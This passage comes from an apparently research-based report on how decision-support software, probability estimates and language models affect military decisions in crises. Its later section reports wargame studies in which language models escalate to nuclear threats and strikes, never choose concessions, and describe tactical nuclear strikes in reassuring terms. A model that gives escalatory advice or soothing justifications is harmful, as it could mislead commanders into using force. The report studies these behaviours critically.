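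Some people respond to what they are told about an algorithm's reliability. In Horowitz and Kahn's sample, people with above-average trust in AI followed a well-tested algorithm more than an untested one, while those with less trust largely ignored the description. The Australian warning may have made trainees discount good labels along with bad ones. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* suggests that warnings can also help, by making people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. In one of its experiments, some participants were told how often the AI was wrong, others how often it was right, and a third group neither. An actual error rate is more useful than a general caution because people can compare it with their own record.

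Experience with a system may influence people more than any description of it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

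These were professionals doing their own job, so the result is a reason not to read too much into the cadets' low error rate. It also suggests that training in the task itself gives people only partial protection. An army that wants officers to catch bad target identifications probably needs to train them to identify targets well without the software, and a course about AI is unlikely to be a substitute.

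### Missed targets, long shifts and orders to trust

Both aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission. Neither could measure errors of omission, because participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not revise their answer when they received no recommendation, and Holbrook's robot always gave an opinion. An omission may be the more dangerous error for people who search for rare threats.

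A US Navy study comes closer to that kind of work. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed, and analysed data from 36. The participants searched sonar images for a few target objects in sessions of up to three hours, spread over 24 hours without sleep. Software circled likely targets, but it missed some and also circled harmless objects, at rates similar to those of the Navy's real system.

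With the software's help, people stayed as accurate as they grew tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because the Navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. People also came to trust the software less, although its accuracy was the same in every session. That drop in trust was unwarranted unless they had trusted the software too much at the start.

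The study can't show that the software protected people from fatigue, because nobody searched without it after a night awake. Each participant did one session without it, in the morning or early evening, while still fairly alert.

The aircraft, robot and face experiments also differ from real operations because their advice was wrong about half the time. A military system that failed that often would probably never enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people follow a rare wrong recommendation from a system that has been right for weeks.

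The stakes were also low. West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey. Real danger might make officers check more carefully or make them more afraid of ignoring a warning that turns out to be true. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

Participants also worked alone and were free to disagree. Testing one person with one source of advice would not detect the problem on the Vincennes, where the air-defence adviser trusted colleagues over the number on his own screen. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation, not the individual soldier's bias. The Strategic Air Command duty officer of 6 June 1980, who had orders to alert bomber crews at any sign of attack, might have done well in any of these experiments and still sent the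 crews to their aircraft. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams to study the effect of such orders.

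## Does advice from a machine, or in numbers, make people readier to use force?

Most experiments on this question suggest that advice in numbers and advice from a machine both make people a little more cautious. These effects are separate, and researchers have mostly tested them one at a time. A figure of 78% on a targeting screen is numerical and comes from a machine, but an intelligence officer can also give a commander a percentage, and software can display a word such as "likely".

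The aircraft and drone experiments measured willingness to follow advice, which is different from readiness to use force. Deferring to a machine leads to more force only when the machine recommends an attack, and an officer who accepts its identification of an aircraft as an airliner holds fire.

### The illusion of rigor

Security officials often avoid numbers on purpose. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered the best prospect of success, but not how good that prospect was. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend".

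Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, use the term "illusions-of-rigor" for the fear that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. A juror may think a defendant is probably guilty and still refuse to convict because the evidence is thin. A percentage shows how probable something is but not how strong the evidence is, so the fear is that a leader who might have hesitated will use force.

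They drew three predictions from the argument. The first was that people given numbers would support proposed actions more. The second, an alternative to the first, was that numbers would add weight to whatever the analysts reported, making good prospects look better and bad ones worse. The third was that people given numbers would be less willing to wait for more information.

To test these predictions, the researchers wrote fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some participants read the analysts' estimates in words and others read them as percentages. The estimates also came in optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions. The participants were 208 officials at the US National War College and 1,458 people online. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue. Most of these 407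 officials were US officers around the rank of colonel. (The study's 3,017 online respondents include those in a second experiment, described below.)

In that neutral version, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, probably in a compound in Syria. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting.

| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when estimates were numerical |
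|---|---|---|
| Air University officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 (from 5.33 to 4.52) |
| War College officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| War College officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Online respondents | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 |
| Online respondents | All | −0.45 |

All three predictions failed. At Air University, numbers also raised support for waiting, from 3.14 to 4.11.

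Numbers made officials clearly more cautious about one kind of raid, and did not significantly increase their support for force in any scenario. The raid was the only scenario both groups read, and their support for it fell by similar amounts. The groups' overall results differ mostly because the War College officials also read drone and aid scenarios, where they hardly reacted to numbers. Even with numbers, the Air University officials still leaned slightly towards the raid, with support at 4.52, above the midpoint of the scale.

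Friedman and colleagues leave open whether this caution came from weighing the risks more carefully or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. The text of the hostage scenario suggests two other explanations.

One explanation is arithmetic. In the numerical version, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance that soldiers could bring them out alive. Multiplying these gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue, little better than a coin toss. In the other version, the hostages were "likely" to be there and the soldiers "very likely" to succeed, which sounds much more promising.

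The other explanation is that the numbers gave worse odds than the words suggested. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of how people usually interpret such terms, which found that "likely" meant about 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. Someone who read the words that way would have imagined a 59% chance of a successful rescue and a 16% risk of harming civilians. The people who received numbers saw 52% and 35%. The scenario did show all seven terms in order, which may have helped people interpret them as intended, but part of the drop in support probably came from the worse odds rather than the precision of the numbers. If so, vague words let leaders imagine better odds than their analysts intended.

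The scenario is also a weak test of how people would treat a computer's numbers. In both versions, the analysts stressed how subjective their judgements were and how incomplete their information was. That warning would dispel an illusion of rigor. A targeting display may show 78% without any such warning, and people may more readily mistake a computed figure than an analyst's guess for a measurement. The Soviet VRYAN scores were computed figures, though their influence on Soviet leaders remains unclear.

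### Why officials' own numbers were worse

Numbers can help a decision only if they are roughly right. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 people online to estimate the chance that each of 35 statements was true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven terms.

The researchers graded the answers with Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49. Raising an answer from 70% to 90% therefore improves the score by only 0.08 if the statement is true, but worsens it by 0.32 if it is false.

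Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for words. This extra certainty explained the gap, which disappeared once the researchers' model accounted for its effect on scores. Choosing from a list of terms may have kept people from giving such extreme answers. An official who is nearly sure but wants to leave room for doubt might write "95%" when free to choose any number, but pick "very likely" from a list, and that term covers much lower probabilities.

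The damage came mainly from the people who were worst at the task. Without the worst quarter, the gap among officials shrank to 5%, and in the better half there was no significant difference. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the researchers had to convert words into numbers. Two other reasonable conversions reduced the gap to 6% and 8%.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, has since studied overconfidence on a much larger scale. He collected 63,130 estimates at four military colleges from 1,894 officials, who came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 95% chance were true only 62% of the time.

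Suppose a commander will strike a building only if there is at least an 80% chance that it is an enemy headquarters. An official says 90%, and the commander orders the strike. If the survey results applied to such judgements, about three in seven strikes ordered on such estimates would hit the wrong building. The 80% rule is meant to keep that share to one in five or less, but it can do so only if the estimates are accurate.

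The officials were also more prone to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they rated as 10% likely to be true were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with 33 points at the high end of the scale. Friedman connects this tendency with leaders who exaggerate threats, and with wars in which both sides overestimate their chances of winning. But it could also make an official too sure that an adversary will back down, so it doesn't always favour the use of force.

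Friedman also tested a remedy. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading a page explaining that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read it. That is a good result for such a short exercise, but even the trained officials did worse than a person who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.250. About 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty, so the training probably did not make officials better at telling true statements from false ones.

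Officials in this larger study were similarly biased whether they answered in words or numbers, so the choice between the two looks less important than it did in 2017. The survey captured quick intuitions, and officials would presumably put more effort into a real assessment. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

Software can be overconfident too, but its errors are easier to measure when it makes the same kind of judgement thousands of times. An army can check how many of the aircraft its software rated 90% likely to be hostile were in fact hostile. It can't check an estimate of the chance that a particular government will attack next week in the same way, because there are too few similar cases.

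### Intelligence from a machine and accidents with a rival's weapon

Friedman's studies involved no machines. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) used two survey experiments to study how AI affects US national security experts' decisions in a crisis between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

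When a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident, experts considered retaliation more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that security professionals forgive a machine's errors less readily than similar human errors.

Distrust of AI could explain both results. Experts who distrust their own side's AI hold back, while experts who distrust a rival's AI are readier to retaliate after an accident. If both sides in a crisis use AI, the overall effect on escalation could depend on whether there is an accident.

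Distrust may not be the only reason for the harsher response. An operator's mistake is not usually a matter of policy, but a government that fields an AI weapon has chosen to accept the risk that it will malfunction, and the experts may have wanted to punish that choice. It is also unclear whether they would react the same way to an accident caused by decision support. If a crew shot down a friendly country's aircraft because the software had mislabelled it, the victim's government might blame the software, the crew or the officials who bought the system.

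Reluctance to act on AI-analysed intelligence is not always good either. If the AI is as accurate as the human analysts, this reluctance is algorithm aversion. It prevents some mistaken attacks, but it could also lead a government to ignore a correct warning.

### A replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested its effect on Israeli military personnel. Their two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). That is far more than took part in the experiments with West Point cadets and Australian trainee officers.

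*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

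Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, uses these results to criticise his own field. He argues that legal and ethical writers often assume officers will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny, and have repeated this so frequently that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. He has a point, because much of that literature relies on accidents and press reports, which rarely show what the same officers would have done if the recommendation had come from a human analyst.

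But a lower approval rate for machine-recommended strikes doesn't by itself rule out automation bias. In an invented example, officers approve 80% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 65% of those recommended by software. If only half of the software's recommendations are right, the officers trust it less than they trust the analysts, but still too much. Detecting this requires comparing how people treat right and wrong recommendations, as in the aircraft experiments.

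The abstract describes the extra detail as "explainable AI", meaning features that show users why a system produced its output, and reports that it reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That is encouraging if the recommendations are good, but explanations that reduce aversion can also make officers readier to approve strikes, including mistaken ones. If the software has confused two men with the same name, a detailed list of the second man's contacts with militants may make a strike on the first look better supported.

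So an army can't rely on explanations to restrain the use of force. Their value depends on whether they help officers reject bad targets and approve good ones. Closing the gap shows only that people trusted the two sources about equally, and they could still have misjudged both.

The experiment's setting also limits what it can establish. It was an experimental survey with simulated decisions, according to the researchers' University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Nobody would die if a participant approved the wrong strike, and no commander was demanding more targets. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

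### Trust among senior officers

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a comparable adversary. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of this technology, which varied randomly in nine features, such as its purpose, its precision and how much control people had over it. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of these features.

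| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and the machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted the technology more when international rules governed it. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether China, Russia or an ally also used it. This is weak evidence against the idea that officers will embrace AI for fear of falling behind. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that it would be a big part of the future.

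Lushenko sees these results as evidence against the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. The officers distinguished between better and worse systems, at least on paper. But he measured trust, not action, and trust can lead to more force or less, depending on what the system recommends.

The scenario also does not closely match Lushenko's subject, AI in strategic decisions. The war has already begun, and the technology operates on land, in the air or in space. Officers learned how many civilians the technology had killed, which nobody knows when deciding whether to act on a recommendation. Lushenko argues that officers judge AI by similar standards at every level of war. This may be true, but the survey did not test it by asking about advice on whether to start a war. He acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

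### How advice could still promote escalation

The strongest argument that decision support leads to more force is that it gives armed forces more targets to choose from. The laws of war allow them to attack many targets but do not require them to. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, points out that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or attack every lawful target. With software, they can find and attack more of those targets.

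He illustrates this with a team of people who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose that officers are very averse to the machine and approve only 40% of its targets, compared with 80% of those found by people. They would approve 80 strikes a year from the human team and 7,300 from the machine. If the army has enough weapons to carry out these strikes, aversion halves the number of strikes on the machine's targets, but there are still about 91 times as many as on the human team's.

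*Black Box Warfare* could therefore be entirely right about individual decisions, and AI could still lead to much more destruction. An experiment that shows both groups the same number of proposed strikes can't detect this effect, because the effect comes from a change in the number of proposals. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory, not as an empirical finding, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. The argument also applies better to a war already under way than to a crisis in which leaders are deciding whether to fight.

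Having more options could also matter in that kind of crisis. A president with a single, very risky plan for a strike may prefer to negotiate, but if software produces ten plans, one may look tolerable. The extra plans could also make a strike less likely if they include a blockade or a warning that nobody had thought of. None of the experiments described here varied the number of options.

Another argument that AI decision support could lead to escalation is that it speeds up military decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, who said in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds what once took hours or even days, though people would always make the final decision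 to shoot. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also describes how these tools can speed up targeting and shorten the time between receiving information and acting on it.

Speed can make a crisis more dangerous by leaving the other side too little time to back down. A government that receives a warning shot needs time to work out what it means, decide to back down and show that it is doing so. It may not have that time if its opponent can prepare the next strike in minutes, and it may also shoot sooner for fear of losing the chance. Horowitz (2026) expects this danger to depend partly on a country's nuclear forces. States that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed than states that fear losing their weapons.

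The third argument is that using a machine spreads the blame. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by leaving a hard decision to a machine. If a strike goes wrong, the officer can assign part of the responsibility to the software or to whoever authorised it. An officer who expects to feel less guilty may take less care.

The experiments give little support to the idea that sharing blame with a machine makes people readier to use force. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from a machine. However, these experiments are a poor test, because participants faced no real blame to pass to a machine. In a real command, fear of blame could push a captain either way. A captain who dismisses a warning that turns out to be true will have to explain why they ignored it, while one who fires on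 a bad recommendation may have to explain why they believed it. Which fear is stronger probably depends on what the service has punished in the past.

### How advice could calm a crisis

Few specialists hold the calmer view. In the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Michael Horowitz writes that those who think AI could strengthen strategic stability (roughly, that nuclear rivals see little reason to strike first) are by far the minority. Yet most experimental evidence on individual decisions fits the calmer view better.

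One argument for giving advice in numbers is that it makes doubt explicit. An adviser who calls a raid the best available option doesn't say whether it is good enough, but one who gives it a 52% chance of success makes the leader consider that question. The officials at Air University responded to numerical estimates by asking for more information, which is usually the safer choice in peacetime, when most alarms are false.

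AI advice can also slow people down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported on a workshop in which experts worked through an imaginary crisis over Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know more about it. Leaders would have to spend time weighing and checking such a system's advice, which could cancel out some of the speed its supporters promise. The workshop was a discussion, not an experiment, and people may stop asking such questions once they are used to a system. Still, leaders using an unfamiliar tool for the first time in a serious crisis could plausibly react the same way.

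Fast analysis can give people more time to decide. If a missile will land in ten minutes, software that compares the satellite and radar data in one minute leaves nine for people to think. But if commanders set the deadline themselves, they may use the faster analysis to act sooner. Speed can therefore calm or escalate a crisis, depending on whether commanders control the deadline.

The weakest part of the calmer view is its reliance on distrust. Distrusting a machine reduces the use of force only when the machine recommends force. An officer who distrusts software might also ignore it when it correctly identifies an approaching aircraft as an airliner, or when it finds no sign of an attack that everybody else expects. The Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computer's altitude reading. *Black Box Warfare* and the main result of Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg concern decisions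 on whether to take military action, so they provide little evidence about how people treat a machine that recommends restraint.

On balance, experiments give little support to the claim that a machine's authority pushes people into approving force they would otherwise refuse. For a war already under way, the more convincing claim is that machines lead to more force by producing more targets, faster. Nobody has tested this directly, but it could be true even if officers aren't gullible. For the period before a war starts, the evidence is too thin to favour either side with much confidence.

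### What nobody has tested together

None of these studies reports a test that combined a machine source, numerical estimates, time pressure and serving commanders.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Officials, online public | Words or numbers from human analysts | Support for acting and for waiting |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | US security experts | AI or human analysis; AI or human operators in an accident | Willingness to act or retaliate |
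| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Software or human officers as the source; amount of detail | Approval of strikes |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Nine features of an AI technology | Trust |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | Right, wrong or no labels on short clips | Decisions to shoot |

Only Dobos and colleagues compared people who had machine advice with people who had none. The other studies compared two kinds of advice, or different versions of one technology. They can suggest what happens when an army replaces analysts with software, or words with percentages, but not whether commanders would have used less force without any advice. Even the Australian experiment tested labels on a video rather than estimates or recommendations.

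The missing combination matters because these effects may interact. A percentage might reduce distrust of a machine by making its output look scientific, or increase distrust by showing how uncertain that output is. Time pressure could change the results even more. The clearest effect of numbers was to make people want to wait for more information, and the extra detail in *Black Box Warfare* helped only because people had time to read it. A Patriot officer with a minute or less to decide has very little time to wait or read.

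## What do language models recommend in a crisis, and are people swayed?

In published simulations, language models have often escalated crises, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. But the results vary so much with the model, the instructions and the rules of the game that they don't show a fixed tendency. No published experiment appears to have tested whether commanders act differently when given a language model's crisis advice.

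### How a planning adviser differs from a classifier

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns in the text it was trained on. The arguments, options and forecasts it produces are much harder to grade than the labels Patriot's software picks from a short list, which an army can compare with what each track turned out to be. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. If the commander picks one and no attack comes, nobody will know whether the advice worked or Russia never planned to attack.

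A model's recommendation also depends on how the officer asks. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that models' decisions changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same one again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other research in which models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options appeared in a different order. Language may matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026), a model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest, after nine rounds that are always the same, and the researchers change only the language of the prompt.

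Users can control some of this variation through a setting called temperature, which determines how often the model picks a less likely word. Varied answers are useful for brainstorming, but they also let a user keep asking until they get the answer they want. If a model recommends a strike in one run out of ten, an officer who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one such recommendation, along with a well-written argument for it.

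### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the game, a US carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and had to plan for China's response.

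GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times in each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count treats all actions as equally important, so a model could match the experts on most of them and still differ on whether to open fire.

This study's results are mixed, although other researchers have cited it as showing that models are more aggressive than experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon select targets. When asked directly for a team's decision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less aggressive answers than the experts. When they first wrote out a discussion among the team members, their decisions became more aggressive and closer to the experts'.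 GPT-4o's decisions tended to become more aggressive than the experts' as the discussions grew longer.

Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Perhaps this was because protecting American lives came first, but the experiment can't confirm that.

The models were also poor at simulating different kinds of people. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions, and the simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". This is a serious weakness in a planning tool, because a staff that used one to predict how a reckless opponent would respond might get much the same answer as for a cautious one.

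### What happened in the nuclear games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

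The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, is more recent and more alarming. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

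| Level reached | All games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 3 times | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These results include threats as well as launches. Signalling can mean just announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. The 76% figure mostly reflects threats to destroy cities rather than attacks on them.

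The other 95% figure, for "tactical use", is more worrying because it is supposed to count nuclear strikes on military targets, but it somewhat overstates deliberate strikes. Payne gave each action a hidden score and counted everything from 450 up as tactical use, including two actions that are only threats. The study mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those occurred in three separate games that never had a strike, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have had one.

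The figures also include accidents. To imitate mistakes and technical failures, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more violent, which could turn a nuclear threat into a limited nuclear strike. Such accidents happened at least once in 86% of games and caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and several tactical strikes in the other. In the third war, Gemini chose all-out war itself.

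GPT-5.2 described those tactical strikes as a "controlled but decisive matching move". A tired staff officer might find that description reassuring, which is one reason to worry about models that write the justifications for their own advice.

The rules rewarded escalation because the side that chose the more violent action each turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". These conditions make it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, a result Payne calls "somewhat alarming".

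The rules did not force the models to escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself in another scenario, the game went nuclear by the fourth turn.

GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the scenario. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest score per game was 175, a level at which a country moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it was 900. Payne interprets this as a sign that training can produce restraint that breaks down when time runs out. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent enemy strike. Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

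Payne also had no human teams play the game, so the study can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Newer versions, which may behave differently, have since replaced all three models. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed between games, which is a good reason to test each new version in several kinds of crisis.

### Can better instructions restrain a model?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and made changes any user could make. The scores below are average escalation scores per nation, where higher means more escalation.

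| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare in these games without any changes. Each nation took an average of 32 actions per game, of which 0.08 were nuclear, or about six nuclear actions out of roughly 2,560 over ten games with eight nations each. There were none with the de-escalation instruction.

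These easy changes had large effects, which shows that a model's escalation score isn't fixed. But the results come from one model, with ten games per change. The games also began in peacetime, whereas some of Rivera's began with an invasion or cyberattack, so the instructions may work less well in a crisis.

Less escalatory advice is not necessarily better advice, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate will probably find some, whether or not backing down is wise. The same method could also increase escalation, since an officer who asks for bold options will probably get them. Lowering the temperature removes rare, extreme answers, but if a model's most likely answer is to attack, it will make the model recommend an attack more consistently.

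### What moves a model towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used a simpler design to find out which facts influence a model's decision. GPT-4o-mini rated, from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion or intervention in each of 640 short scenarios. The scenarios covered five kinds of war and every combination of seven facts, each with a high and a low version. The model rated each scenario 100 times, and its average rating was about 35.

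High domestic support raised the rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by only about 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. If all seven facts were set to their high versions, domestic support and the chance of victory would together outweigh these four drawbacks by roughly 20 points.

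Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths mattered least among the costs, but the study's design partly explains this. High civilian deaths meant at least 10,000 and low meant up to 5,000, so the two could differ by only a factor of two, while high and low military deaths differed by at least a factor of ten. No people rated the same scenarios for comparison. Human leaders surely care about victory and public support too, and they might produce a similar pattern.

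The choice of model mattered more than any single fact. The same factors influenced most of the other models Chupilkin tested, but average ratings ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A headquarters that switched models could get very different advice about the same crisis.

Even the ranking of models seems to depend on the test. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents a benchmark of seven models. According to Elbaum and Panter, it covered 400 scenarios, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated far less than a small Llama model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the highest ratings in the other study, though that study compared it with different models.

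### Why do the models escalate?

Researchers disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the writing that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that enemies will believe their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

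Another explanation is the training that comes afterwards, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In Rivera's study, the model that escalated most was the only one without this training, which a Stanford HAI policy brief takes as a sign of the training's importance. But one model is weak evidence, and GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that the effect of such training may not hold in every situation.

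In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the games themselves cause AI players to escalate. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

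They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. They admit they don't know which difference mattered, and propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario to find out.

The evidence suggests that more than one of these explanations is right. All the leading models have presumably learned from much the same books on strategy, so the books alone can't explain why the models behave so differently under the same rules. The rules and goals must matter too, since the same model can be passive in one game and use nuclear weapons in another.

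If League and Dawson are right about goals, this is not very reassuring for commanders. A military staff nearly always has an objective and normally includes it in the prompt. For example, an officer who asks how to reopen a strait by Friday has given the model a goal and a deadline.

Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A crisis adviser that does this could confidently recommend a plan that suits a past crisis rather than the current one.

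### Does the advice change what people do?

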